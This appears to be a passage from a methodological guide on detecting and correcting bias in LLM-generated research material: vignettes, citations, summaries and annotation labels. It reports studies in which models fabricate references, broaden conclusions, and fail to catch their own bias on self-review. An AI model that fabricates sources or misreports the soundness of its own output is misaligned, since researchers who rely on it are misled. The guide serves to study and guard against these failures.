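Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Its bias on direct questions about race fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But in word-association tasks, the rate at which it linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with 50% for random choice. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the rate was only 38.5%. Experiments on a smaller version suggest that the post-trained model processed "black" and "white" as colours,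 so the safeguards it had learned for race were not activated. Vignettes normally use names, so the highest rates from word tasks may overstate the risk of stereotyping in vignettes.

The workshop task also forces a comparison, and GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. A researcher who requests "one rural patient and one urban patient" in a single prompt is asking for a similar comparison. Requesting each case in a new conversation is probably safer.

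A model's review of its own output is not a dependable check for stereotypes. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 moderate its own answers, it largely failed to detect the bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) had more success by asking ChatGPT the question in its title, and ChatGPT then pointed out the bias in its word associations. However, that question encourages the model to admit a fault, and a single admission doesn't show that the model would leave unbiased answers alone, which a useful check must also do.

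### The swap test

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) explains that researchers can't observe the same patient with a different gender, but they can run a swap test, which gives a model the same case with only the gender changed. If the outputs differ by more than they do across repeated runs of one prompt, the change in gender caused the difference, though the test can't show why.

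The Kenyan team could run the test on its vignettes as follows.

1. Choose one attribute and write the prompt around it. For example: "Write a 120-word case history of a 27-year-old woman at her second antenatal visit in western Kenya. She lives in a village." The other version has "town" in place of "village".
2. Hold the rest fixed, including the model version, settings and symptoms. The team should also turn off memory and personalisation. In McKenna and Tshuma's study, ChatGPT placed "Sioux McKenna" in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, but when McKenna was logged in as herself, it described a researcher in Makhanda, South Africa.
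3. Repeat each version many times, in new conversations and with several wordings.
4. Write the coding rules, remove place names and other obvious clues, shuffle the cases, and have two people code them independently. The coders can also guess which version each case came from. If they are right much more often than half the time, the blinding has failed.
5. Compare the results with a baseline chosen in advance.

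*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (2025) compared 33 versions of each of its 100 cases, all with sociodemographic details, to a baseline version without them. This design shows which details change an answer, but a case without them may not be neutral. In the South African stories, the character "Jo-Anne Mitchell", whose name has no clear racial signal, got much the same treatment as characters with white-sounding names. Real data make a better baseline for frequencies.

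Published swap tests also show that a bias can run in an unexpected direction and that a detectable difference can be trivial. Zack and colleagues changed the patient's race and gender in written cases and found that GPT-4 rated White men as the most likely to be exaggerating their pain, the reverse of a familiar stereotype about Black patients. Krieger and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 50 real hospital notes and ran each version through GPT-4o 100 times. Its diagnoses were less accurate for women in eight notes and more accurate in three. But in one of those eight, a case of coronary artery disease, the difference was too small for any doctor to notice, with the correct diagnosis ranked 3.06 on average for the woman and 3.03 for the man.

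### An example with counts

Suppose the Kenyan team generates 100 cases per version, and the coders record whether each patient has attended secondary school. The figures are invented.

| | Village | Town | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic register | 44% | 62% | 18 points |
| Generated cases | 28 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 46 points |

With proportions p₁ and p₂ and n cases per version, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is approximately

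(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

This gives a gap of 46 ± 12 points, or 34 to 58. The gap in the register is 18 points, well below that range, so the model exaggerates it by about 28 points. Of these, 16 come from giving village patients too little schooling and 12 from giving town patients too much. Without the register, the team might have attributed the whole 46-point gap to the model.

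Five cases per version would have been nearly useless. A model that matched the register perfectly would still show a gap of 40 points or more 36% of the time. The biased model in the table would show a gap of 20 points or less, about the same as the register's, 27% of the time. Even 25 cases per version leave a margin of error of about 25 points either way. If the team uses several wordings, it should also calculate the gap for each one. Cases from the same wording tend to resemble each other, which makes the formula's interval too narrow.

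The coders can count portrayals in the same way, for example by marking whether the patient makes any decision herself. Clinic registers don't record this, so the team could ask local midwives to write cases from the same prompts as a baseline. The comparison would at least show whether the model's cases are more stereotyped than the midwives'.

### Where a swap test goes wrong

Names signal more than ethnicity. "Nompilo Tshuma" and "Schalk" differ in gender and language as well as race, and may suggest different social classes. If the character's job changes with the name, any of these differences could be the cause. Using several names per group helps, provided local people have said what each name suggests to them. Stating the job and schooling in the prompt separates ethnicity from class better, but the test can then no longer detect stereotypes about jobs or schooling.

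A difference between versions may also be correct. Zack and colleagues left out cases of lower abdominal pain because the possible diagnoses differ between women and men. A swap test on such a case would count a medically justified difference as bias. The Kenyan register can also mislead, since it covers only women who came to the clinic. If those with the least schooling stay away, the register will overstate how educated village women are.

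### Comparing the remedies

Before trying a remedy, the team should measure what the model does by default. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (2025) left out all demographic instructions to establish a baseline that later fixes could improve on.

Telling the model to be fair is unreliable. When Zack and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease, whatever the real distribution. In the Kenyan study, the instruction "make the patients diverse" might produce a German expatriate in a village clinic or a first-time mother of 52. Asking GPT-4 to consider each disease's prevalence changed little. That isn't surprising, because a model that writes one patient per conversation has no record of the others and could match the register's 44% only by choosing at random in the right proportions. Docking and colleagues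 suggest showing the model its earlier cases, but they did not test this.

Fixing the demographics before generation is more dependable. The team draws patients from the register, removes anything that could identify them, and puts each patient's age, schooling and job into a prompt. All three details should come from the same patient, because mixing details from different patients could produce a 19-year-old retired teacher. The demographic frequencies then match the register's, apart from chance variation. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) points out that random sampling can fill a set with similar common cases and omit rare but dangerous conditions. With only eight vignettes, the team might reserve one for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy.

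Supplying these details may also make stereotyped portrayals less likely. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, cites a study in which GPT-3.5 showed biases about age, disability and class when prompts lacked context. But the model still generates the rest of the story, so the coders need to check the portrayals again.

Even case descriptions that match the register perfectly would be a poor test of the claim "Nurses give rural women simpler advice", because the village patients would have less schooling and nurses might simplify their advice for that reason. A better design uses one text that a midwife has approved and changes only "village" to "town". Each nurse reads one version, chosen at random. Schooling and portrayal are then identical in both versions, but every detail has to be plausible in either place,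 which rules out a two-hour walk to the clinic. If the team wants to know instead how nurses advise typical patients, it can use the register-based set, but it must then state in the paper that the difference in advice reflects schooling as well as residence.

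## Which works a model cites and how it summarises them

Every paper in the Kenyan team's literature review has to exist, unlike the patients in its vignettes, who can be invented. A list of real references can still favour famous work and omit studies with conflicting findings, and a summary can present a finding about one group of people as true of everyone. The team already expects the model to cite too few papers from Kenyan journals, so the team's claim that no earlier study exists could be wrong.

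### How many of the references are real?

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) prompted ten commercial models for references on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program searched three scholarly databases for each of the 69,557 references the models gave. The share it could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models were small or mid-sized and worked without web search, so a leading model that can search would probably do better.

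Many of the unconfirmed references were real. The program scored each match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and confirmed references that scored 80 or more. Title points depend on the share of distinct words across the two titles that appear in both. If a model gives the right authors and year but omits the subtitle, leaving 6 of the title's 12 words, the reference earns 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 points and fails, even though a reader could still find the paper. Naser classed scores from 65 to 79 as "probable", and 71 of 75 such references were judged genuine in a follow-up check with web search. Counting probable matches as real lowers the range from 11–57% to 9–24%.

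The error rate also depends on the request. When the models had to recall recent advances from memory, 74% of their references failed the strict test, compared with 55% when they had to recall the most important papers on a topic. The rate for all 69,557 references was 42%, so the total must include easier prompts, apparently those in which a model only had to pick five papers from a list. Someone who asks one of these models for recent papers without search should expect a rate closer to 74% than to 42%.

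Models invent references more often on obscure subjects. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders. Antenatal care in western Kenya is probably also a less familiar subject.

Naser's control prompts told the models not to cite anything, and the 3,030 control answers contained no references. Naser also concludes from this that models fabricate references only when asked for them, but the result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

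### When accuracy and fame rise together

The references Naser could confirm were mostly to well-known work. Their median citation count ranged from about 360 to 1,130 across models, while Naser puts the medians for the four fields at 50 to 100. The table compares an older and a newer model from each of two developers.

| Model | References given | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed if "probable" counts as real | Median citations of confirmed works | Free to read |
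|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% | 743 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% | 1,036 | 91.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% | 743 | 82.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 362 | 77.3% |

GPT-5-mini was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, and its references were more highly cited. Between the two Haiku models, accuracy and citation counts both fell. Accuracy and citation counts may move together because a much-cited paper appears in thousands of reference lists in the training text, which makes a model more likely to reproduce its details correctly. A model that gives only the references it is likely to get right will then give mostly much-cited ones, and GPT-5-mini did give fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini. But two pairs are too few to establish a rule, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the third most accurate model, had a lower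 median citation count (668) than GPT-4o-mini. A researcher who checked only whether references exist would see the move to GPT-5-mini as an improvement and miss the shift towards much-cited papers.

The comparison with the field medians probably overstates the bias. In half of the prompts that relied on memory, Naser requested famous work by asking for "the most important and influential papers". The medians also seem to include papers that the models picked from a supplied list. A fairer baseline would be the works that a human author cited for the same purpose.

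### Filling the same gap as a human author

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, built that baseline from 1,746 papers presented at three natural language processing conferences in 2025. They removed 63,944 sentences containing citations, one at a time, and had six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, write a replacement for each. They gave the models the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading, the sentences on either side of the gap and the number of works to cite. The papers were published after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the removed sentences.

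Another LLM, which was not told which works were cited, then labelled each sentence's citation as supporting the paper's argument, contrasting with it, or merely mentioning earlier work. Of the human citations, 21% were supporting and 19% contrasting. The models wrote fewer contrasting citations (11 to 17%), and five of the six wrote more supporting ones, up to 41%. In one gap, the human authors had objected that LLMs fail to use "theory of mind", a grasp of what others think, when making decisions. GPT-5.1 instead wrote that LLMs show signs of theory of mind, and cited a different paper.

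Some of the drop in contrasting citations could be guesswork, since the sentences around a gap don't always show that an objection is coming. But a model that always guessed the most common type, a mere mention, would also write fewer supporting citations, and GPT-5.1 wrote more of them. Giving it the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract left contrasting citations at 10 to 11% of its output. Errors by the labelling model don't explain the shift either, because three human annotators saw it too in a sample of 77 sentences. By majority vote, contrasting citations fell from 26% in the originals to 18% in GPT-5.1's versions, and supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%.

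Giving GPT-5.1 live web search barely changed the tone of its citations. In a sample of 599 gaps, chosen so that a third of the human citations were contrasting, 10.9% of GPT-5.1's citations were contrasting without search and 10.2% with it. Liu and colleagues report only tone for this test, so it doesn't show whether search leads the model to cite less famous work.

The models' choice of works also differed from that of the human authors. The gap in citation counts was widest for supporting citations, where the works DeepSeek-V3.2 chose had about 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices, and those GPT-5.1 chose had about 3.6 times as many. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, where Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose less-cited work than the human authors did. But the works the models chose for contrast were 1.6 to 3.3 years older, so in a fast-moving field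 a model could be disputing a position that its defenders have already revised.

These comparisons cover only references that Liu and colleagues could find in a database. They found 87% of the human references but 40% to 82% of the models', depending on the model. If models garble the titles of obscure papers more often, famous papers will be overrepresented among the references found. Either way, a researcher who keeps only the references that can be verified will end up with disproportionately famous papers. An earlier study by Algaba and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models broadly follow human citation habits but favour high-impact work more strongly.

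Human authors cited themselves or a direct coauthor in 7 to 10% of cases, while the models cited those people in at most 1.6%. The prompt never named the paper's authors, so the models had little chance to favour them or their coauthors. The result might differ for a researcher who pastes in a draft with their name on it, or whose chatbot remembers earlier conversations. A lower rate is also not necessarily better, since close colleagues may be the right people to cite, particularly on a narrow subject.

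### Do references favour men or rich countries?

Studies of gender and country seem to contradict one another, largely because they set different tasks and use different baselines.

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) is the cleanest test of whether authors' gender affects which works a model cites. For 660 articles in 22 fields, the study took works that each article cited and replaced their authors' names with invented men's or women's names. Four models then chose the ten most relevant works from pools of 20 to 48, and each work appeared under both kinds of name. When men's and women's names were equally common, no model significantly preferred either. In unequal pools, GPT-4o favoured papers with men's names even when they were in the minority, while Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku tended to favour whichever gender was more common.

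These effects were small. He's measure is

(m − f) / (m + f),

where m and f are the rates at which a model picks men's and women's papers. GPT-4o's highest score across all fields was 0.042, which makes m/f equal to 1.042/0.958, or about 1.09. In other words, the same paper had a 9% better chance under men's names. An instruction to treat all authors neutrally made little difference. Deleting the names before the model ranks the papers removes the problem at its source, at least for a researcher who doesn't need to know who wrote them at that stage.

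In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three models name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI. The lists didn't differ significantly in gender, race or country from a reference list of scholars, most of them men, chosen largely for their citation counts. The models' lists were therefore about as male as the top of the field, but this doesn't show that they represent everyone who works in it.

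The same baseline explains why Tian and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that models favour highly cited work. The papers the models recommended had fewer citations than those in the reference list, but hardly any list could have had more, since citation counts were also the main basis for choosing the reference papers. Tian and colleagues also found a preference for recent papers, whereas Liu and colleagues found one for older papers, but the two studies used different baselines. Tian and colleagues compared the models' recommendations with a collection of classics, while Liu and colleagues compared them with works that authors cited in 2025, typically two or three years after publication.

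*Remembering Unequally* (Kalhor and Mashhadi, 2025) also breaks down by region the coauthor test described earlier, in which models recalled the collaborators of famous researchers about twice as well as those of less-cited ones. It compared the models' answers with two databases for 1,596 researchers in eight regions. Measured against OpenAlex, which lists an average of 172 coauthors per researcher, DeepSeek R1 recalled the coauthors of highly cited researchers better in every region. Measured against Google Scholar, which lists about 15, the model showed no statistically significant gap in sub-Saharan Africa. Kalhor and Mashhadi take this as a sign that the training data covers less-cited researchers there relatively well. But a gap also narrows when a model recalls both groups poorly, and this result depends on which database is used, so it gives a Kenyan team little reassurance.

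Two audits from 2026 examined which scholars a model recommends, which is related to, but not the same as, which papers it cites. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 models to recommend physicists. Adding web search to two Gemini models made their lists less diverse in gender and ethnicity, with at most a modest gain in accuracy. Asking for a diverse list made the lists more diverse, but more of the names then failed the accuracy check, which looked for each name in the records of the American Physical Society. Some of these "errors" may be real physicists who publish elsewhere.

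*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a later study in the same series, audited 43 models in six disciplines. Each prompt gave the model a role in a particular country, such as a PhD student in Ecuador looking for an advisor. Compared with Germany, the share of recommended scholars who worked in the named country was about 30 percentage points lower for Ecuador and 18 points higher for Japan. The language of the prompt made almost no difference. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues count a scholar from another country as an error, although the prompt never asked for someone local. If the result is read only as a measure of how often local scholars appear, it suggests that naming Kenya in the prompt may not be enough to bring up many Kenyan researchers.

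When the prompt asked for ten scholars instead of one, the share who worked in the requested field also fell by about 42 percentage points. A team could ask for a few names on each subtopic, though the audit didn't test whether this helps.

Together, these studies provide better evidence that models prefer famous papers than that they prefer papers by men or from rich countries. These preferences are hard to separate. If papers from Kenya have fewer citations than papers from the United States, a model that favours famous papers will underrepresent Kenya even if the country itself doesn't affect its choices.

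### Does it help to keep only what several models agree on?

Naser proposes an easy filter, which is to keep only the references that several models give for the same prompt. Titles from a single model matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more. Repeating a prompt with one model worked similarly, since invented titles tend to vary between runs. References that appeared in only one of three runs were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared at least twice.

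The filter could make the preference for famous work much stronger. This is an inference, because Naser doesn't report citation counts for the references that pass. Suppose each model has an 80% chance of naming a famous paper and a 20% chance of naming an equally relevant but little-known one, a ratio of four to one. If three models answer independently, all three will name the famous paper 51% of the time (0.8³) and the little-known one 0.8% of the time (0.2³), a ratio of 64 to one. If the filter instead requires a paper to appear in at least two of three independent runs of one model, the famous paper will pass about 90% of the time and the little-known one about 10%, a ratio of about nine to one.

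Real models are not independent, which weakens the effect. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, though most pairs of models shared only 15 to 25%. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 weakly support the inference, since its references overlapped least with other models' and were among the least famous. But it also had the most unconfirmed references, which alone would lower the overlap.

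The 95.6% may also be too high. If it includes the prompts that supplied a list of real papers, as the overall error rates apparently do, some of the agreed references were certain to be real. Agreement is more useful for deciding which references to check first than for deciding which to keep. Searching a database for a title takes about a minute and can confirm an obscure paper as easily as a famous one.

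### What summaries leave out

Once the team has a list of real papers, it may ask a model to summarise them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three signs that a conclusion had become broader:

- a claim with no quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective", in place of one about a specific number or share of people
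- the present tense in place of the past
- a recommendation in place of a description.

In a set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts contained one in 65 cases, and in 80 cases when it was asked to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models compared, that request nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%, but people who use a chatbot's website usually can't change that setting.

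Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in up to 73% of cases, while the summaries from three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the newer models in their sample tended to do worse. They ran their last tests in March 2025, so current models may behave differently.

They also compared models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but that treats odds as probabilities. If 30% of the expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, or a probability of 68%, which is a little more than twice as likely.

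Some of these changes are harmless. A shift from "improved" to "improves" may just be house style, but the most frequent change, the loss of a quantity, is harder to excuse. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the original conclusions were justified. They treated any broadening as an error because the prompt had asked only for a summary. Liao and colleagues found the opposite bias in editing, where some models added needless qualifications to get papers through peer review. A draft could have both problems, hedging the team's own results too much while overstating results from the papers it cites.

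Summaries can also omit details about who took part in a study. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) introduces DemogSummary, a dataset built from 44 systematic reviews, each about children, adults or older adults. Three models read the abstracts of the studies in each review and wrote an abstract for the review. Aghaebe and colleagues measured retention, the share of age details in the published review abstract that also appeared in the generated one.

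Retention was lowest for reviews about adults, possibly because "adult" seems too ordinary to mention. But a reader who sees no age may assume that a treatment also suits children. The evidence on invented details is less clear. Aghaebe and colleagues report in their abstract that these were more common for underrepresented groups, but in their introduction that they were most common for adults. Their measure also counts an age detail as invented if the published review abstract omits it, even when it came from one of the studies. The three models, GPT-4.1 Nano, Qwen2.5-14B and Longformer, were small or old, so the study shows a kind of loss to look for, but not how often current models cause it.

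### How a local result becomes a general one

Much research uses participants from societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). A summary of such a study that leaves out the population turns a local result into a claim about everyone. Each sentence in this invented example seems to follow from the one above it.

| Where it appears | Sentence |
|---|---|
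| The original paper | "Among 412 first-time mothers at two Toronto hospitals, text reminders raised attendance from 71% to 79%" |
| A summary of the paper | "Text reminders improve attendance among first-time mothers" |
| A summary of several papers | "Text reminders improve antenatal attendance" |
| The team's draft | "Clinics should send text reminders" |

The missing words could change the answer. Suppose reminders help only women who have their own phone, and nearly every woman in the Toronto study had one. In a district where only half of women have their own phone, the gain would be about four points instead of eight, even if nothing else differed. It would be smaller still if some of those women couldn't read the messages.

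Combining studies makes the loss harder to notice. If nine trials from rich countries found a benefit and one from rural Kenya found none, a model might write, "Nine of ten trials found that reminders work." That is accurate, but it makes the Kenyan trial look like an exception to a general rule, although for this team it is the only trial from a comparable place.

### Checking a literature review

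Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for checking a generated literature review, but the evidence suggests starting with an independent search before anyone asks a model, as with the team's other lists. The search should cover a general database, a regional one such as African Journals Online, and the references in recent East African reviews, using both English and Swahili terms. Sorting the results by date keeps citation counts from affecting which papers appear first. This step should also include the local specialist's list of 20 papers from the pilot test.

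Next, the team finds and opens every paper on the model's list. If a title is wrong, they search further before deleting the reference, because the paper may still exist. When Liu and colleagues audited 100 of GPT-5.1's references that their database search had missed, 51 were real works with inaccurate titles, 21 were correct and 28 were fabricated. If models garble references to little-known papers more often, deleting every imperfect reference would remove the papers the team was worried about losing.

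The team can then compare the two lists. The figures here are invented.

| | Independent search | Model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Real, relevant works | 40 | 30 |
| Studies carried out in East Africa | 18 (45%) | 4 (13%) |
| Works in a language other than English | 3 | 0 |
| Median year of publication | 2020 | 2016 |
| Median citation count | 14 | 210 |
| Works that dispute the draft's main claim | 7 (18%) | 1 (3%) |

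Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so some of the difference between 14 and 210 reflects age. Comparing only papers from the same few years is fairer. The independent search is also an imperfect baseline because databases, too, cover some countries poorly. The team should keep any useful papers on the model's list that the search missed. The coverage check described earlier can show whether whole theoretical traditions are missing, which counts by country and year don't measure.

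To find opposing work, the team has to search separately for the opposite of each main claim in the draft, using phrases such as "no effect" or "did not improve". It can also ask the model which studies disagree, then verify the answers like any other references. Someone also has to confirm that each paper cited in support of a claim does support it, because, as the theory-of-mind example shows, a model can easily express agreement where a human author objected.

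Last, the team records who took part in the study behind each finding in the draft, how many there were, where and when. These details should come from the paper's methods section, since the abstract may omit them. The team then uses them to limit the claim, as in "At two Toronto hospitals, text reminders raised attendance among first-time mothers." At ten minutes a paper, opening and recording the 30 works on the model's list takes five of the six hours the team set aside for this entry, so the independent search needs its own time in the schedule.

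The claim that no earlier study exists needs the most care, because a model's failure to name one is very weak evidence that none exists. If the independent search also finds nothing, the team can write "We searched three databases in English and Swahili in March and found no study of how rural clinics here treat women." Readers can then judge the search, and anyone who knows of a study can point to it.

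## When model output is the data: estimating and correcting the error

When a model labels thousands of interview answers or fills in a questionnaire in place of people, its output goes straight into a percentage or a regression. Readers might object to a biased literature review, but nobody reads most of this output, and its errors alone can produce a finding.

### A difference that isn't there

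Suppose the Kenyan team follows up its interviews with a larger survey in two regions, one where women answer in Swahili and one where they answer in Dholuo. An LLM marks each answer that complains of disrespectful staff. In each region, 30% of answers actually contain such a complaint. As in the pilot test, the model detects 90% of complaints in Swahili and 70% in Dholuo. In both languages, it also wrongly marks 5% of the answers that contain no complaint.

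If p is the true rate, s the share of real complaints that the model detects and f its false positive rate, the model will report

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

The result is 30.5% for the Swahili region (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) and 24.5% for the Dholuo region (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05). The six-point gap comes entirely from differential error, an error rate that differs between the groups a study compares.

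The usual significance test divides the gap by its standard error to get z, and most journals treat a z above 1.96 as significant.

| Answers per region | Reported gap | Standard error | z | Chance of a "significant" result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 points | 4.5 points | 1.3 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 6 points | 1.4 points | 4.3 | 99% |

With 200 answers per region, the team would probably report no clear difference. With 2,000, it would almost certainly announce one.

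Errors at the same rate in both regions would do less harm. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, and the model detected 90% of complaints and mislabeled 5% of non-complaints in both languages, it would report 30.5% and 22%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 8.5 but keep its direction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly explains that in regressions, purely random error weakens an estimated relationship, while error tied to the variables under study can push it either way and even reverse its sign.

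Overall accuracy does not show how biased an estimate is. The team in this example could truthfully report that its model labels 90.5% of the answers correctly. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. Labels that were wrong at random 15% of the time gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were about 94% accurate, but missed 25% of side effects among treated patients and 1% among the others, gave 0.37. Equally accurate labels gave 1.43 when the misses were mainly among untreated patients.

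A model's error rate differs more between demographic groups on some datasets than on others, so a team has to measure it. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared model labels with individual people's judgements on three datasets. On two, the error rate varied little between groups. On the third, the model disagreed with Black evaluators 38% of the time and with evaluators from other ethnic groups 23 to 30% of the time.

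### Conclusions that change with the model or the prompt

Published findings can change in the same way when a model replaces the original coders. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which trained raters had scored the children's essays and the programme's effect was 0.44. They had eight open models score the essays with the same rubric. Every model's scores gave a smaller positive effect, from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B). The scores from gpt-oss-120B agreed best with the human raters' scores, but those from Gemma-3-27B gave the closest estimate of the effect.

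Their second case was a study of Russian state television, which had found that reports linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Two of the eight models reversed that result, so a researcher who happened to choose one of them, such as Gemma-3-27B, would have reached the opposite conclusion. The original labels may also contain mistakes, because they came from crowdworkers and the task was subtle.

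Running several models would not have been enough in the literacy trial. All eight model estimates fell between 0.19 and 0.35, below the human estimate of 0.44, so a team that reported the full range would have looked careful but still missed the human estimate.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often statistical conclusions change when model labels replace human ones. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using 18 models and several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "texts from group A are more often labelled X than texts from group B", once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, labels from GPT-4o, which was among the strongest models tested, showed one 26% of the time. Where the human labels showed a significant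 difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. These models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the exercise at this scale with models from late 2026.

These rates somewhat overstate the problem. If a test gives a p-value of 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with model labels, it counts as an error, although the two results are practically identical. The error rate peaked near the 0.05 threshold, but errors were also common well away from it.

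Whether a prompt was brief or detailed, or included examples, explained less than 1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could account for. Yet by choosing among all the models and prompts, a researcher could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none, and for 70% using only the seven best models. Both findings can be true if rewording a prompt changes the labels unpredictably. In that case, a "better" prompt offers little protection, and researchers who try many prompts and keep one can easily mislead themselves. Settling on one model and prompt before the pilot test guards against this. A team that wants to compare several should choose them in advance and report every outcome.

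### Correcting the estimate with a validation sample

Labelling all 2,000 Dholuo answers by hand would take about 67 hours, at two minutes each. Labelling a random 400 takes about 13 and is enough to estimate the model's bias. On average, a sample of that size would look like this:

| | Model reports a complaint | Model reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person finds a complaint | 84 | 36 | 120 |
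| Person finds none | 14 | 266 | 280 |
| Total | 98 | 302 | 400 |

The correction adds the average difference between the two sets of labels to the model's estimate for the whole region:

corrected rate = model's rate in all 2,000 answers + average of (human label − model label) in the 400.

If a complaint is coded as 1 and no complaint as 0, the difference is +1 for the 36 missed complaints, −1 for the 14 false ones and 0 for the rest. The average difference is 22/400, or 5.5 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 24.5% to 30%. A real sample would give a result near 30% rather than exactly 30%. The correction has a standard error of 1.7 points. Including the uncertainty from interviewing 2,000 women rather than everyone in the region brings the total standard error to about 1.9 points.

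The Swahili region needs its own sample. Misses and false alarms nearly cancel in that region, so the correction is about −0.5 points and the result is again 30%. The corrected gap is zero, with a standard error of 2.4 points if that sample also has 400 answers.

Pooling the two samples and applying one average correction would be a mistake, because it would add 2.5 points to both regions, giving 33% and 27%, and leave the false six-point gap unchanged.

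### Two general methods

The 400 hand labels alone would have given an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The model's labels are worth keeping only because they reduce that figure. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) aims to get as much as possible out of them. As Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, it starts from the hand labels and adjusts them:

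estimate = H − λ × (m − M).

H is the average human label in the sample, m is the average model label in the same sample, and M is the average model label in the full set. If the sample contains a higher share of model-detected complaints than the full set, it probably contains a higher share of real ones too, so the formula moves the estimate down. The weight λ sets how far the estimate moves. At λ = 0 the model's labels have no effect, and at λ = 1 the formula gives the correction above. The best value depends on how well the model's labels track the human ones. For the Dholuo answers it is about 0.74, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. The team would have needed roughly 650 hand labels to reach that standard error without the model.

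PPI is valid even when the model is inaccurate or biased, but the hand-labelled answers must come from the same population as the rest, so 400 answers from the clinic nearest the main road would not do. The model must also be independent of the sample, so the team cannot use the hand-labelled answers to improve its prompt. The guarantee holds for large samples, so a particular small sample may still give a poor correction.

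Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies the correction to each text. Let g be a prediction of the human label and π the probability that the team chose that text for hand-labelling. The corrected label is

g + (human label − g)/π for a hand-labelled text, and g for any other.

In the simplest version, g is the model's own label. Here π is 400/2,000, or 0.2, so each disagreement counts five times. A missed complaint becomes 0 + 5 = 5, and a false one becomes 1 − 5 = −4. Neither value makes sense for a single answer, but they add up correctly. The model reported 490 complaints in the full set. The 36 misses add 180 and the 14 false alarms remove 70, which gives 600 out of 2,000, or 30%. In the full method, a second program learns from the hand labels to make a better prediction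 than the raw model label. The program that predicts a text's label is never trained on that text's own human label.

The corrected labels can then go into a regression with age, distance to the clinic or any other variable the team has recorded. This matters because a model can also make more mistakes on answers from, for example, older women, and correcting by region alone would leave that bias in any comparison by age. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. With DSL, the intervals had the correct coverage.

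DSL's main requirement is that the team knows π for every text and that π is never zero. The team may label more Dholuo answers than Swahili ones, as long as it records the probabilities. It cannot label only the answers that the model labeled with low confidence, because the model's high-confidence mistakes would then have no chance of correction.

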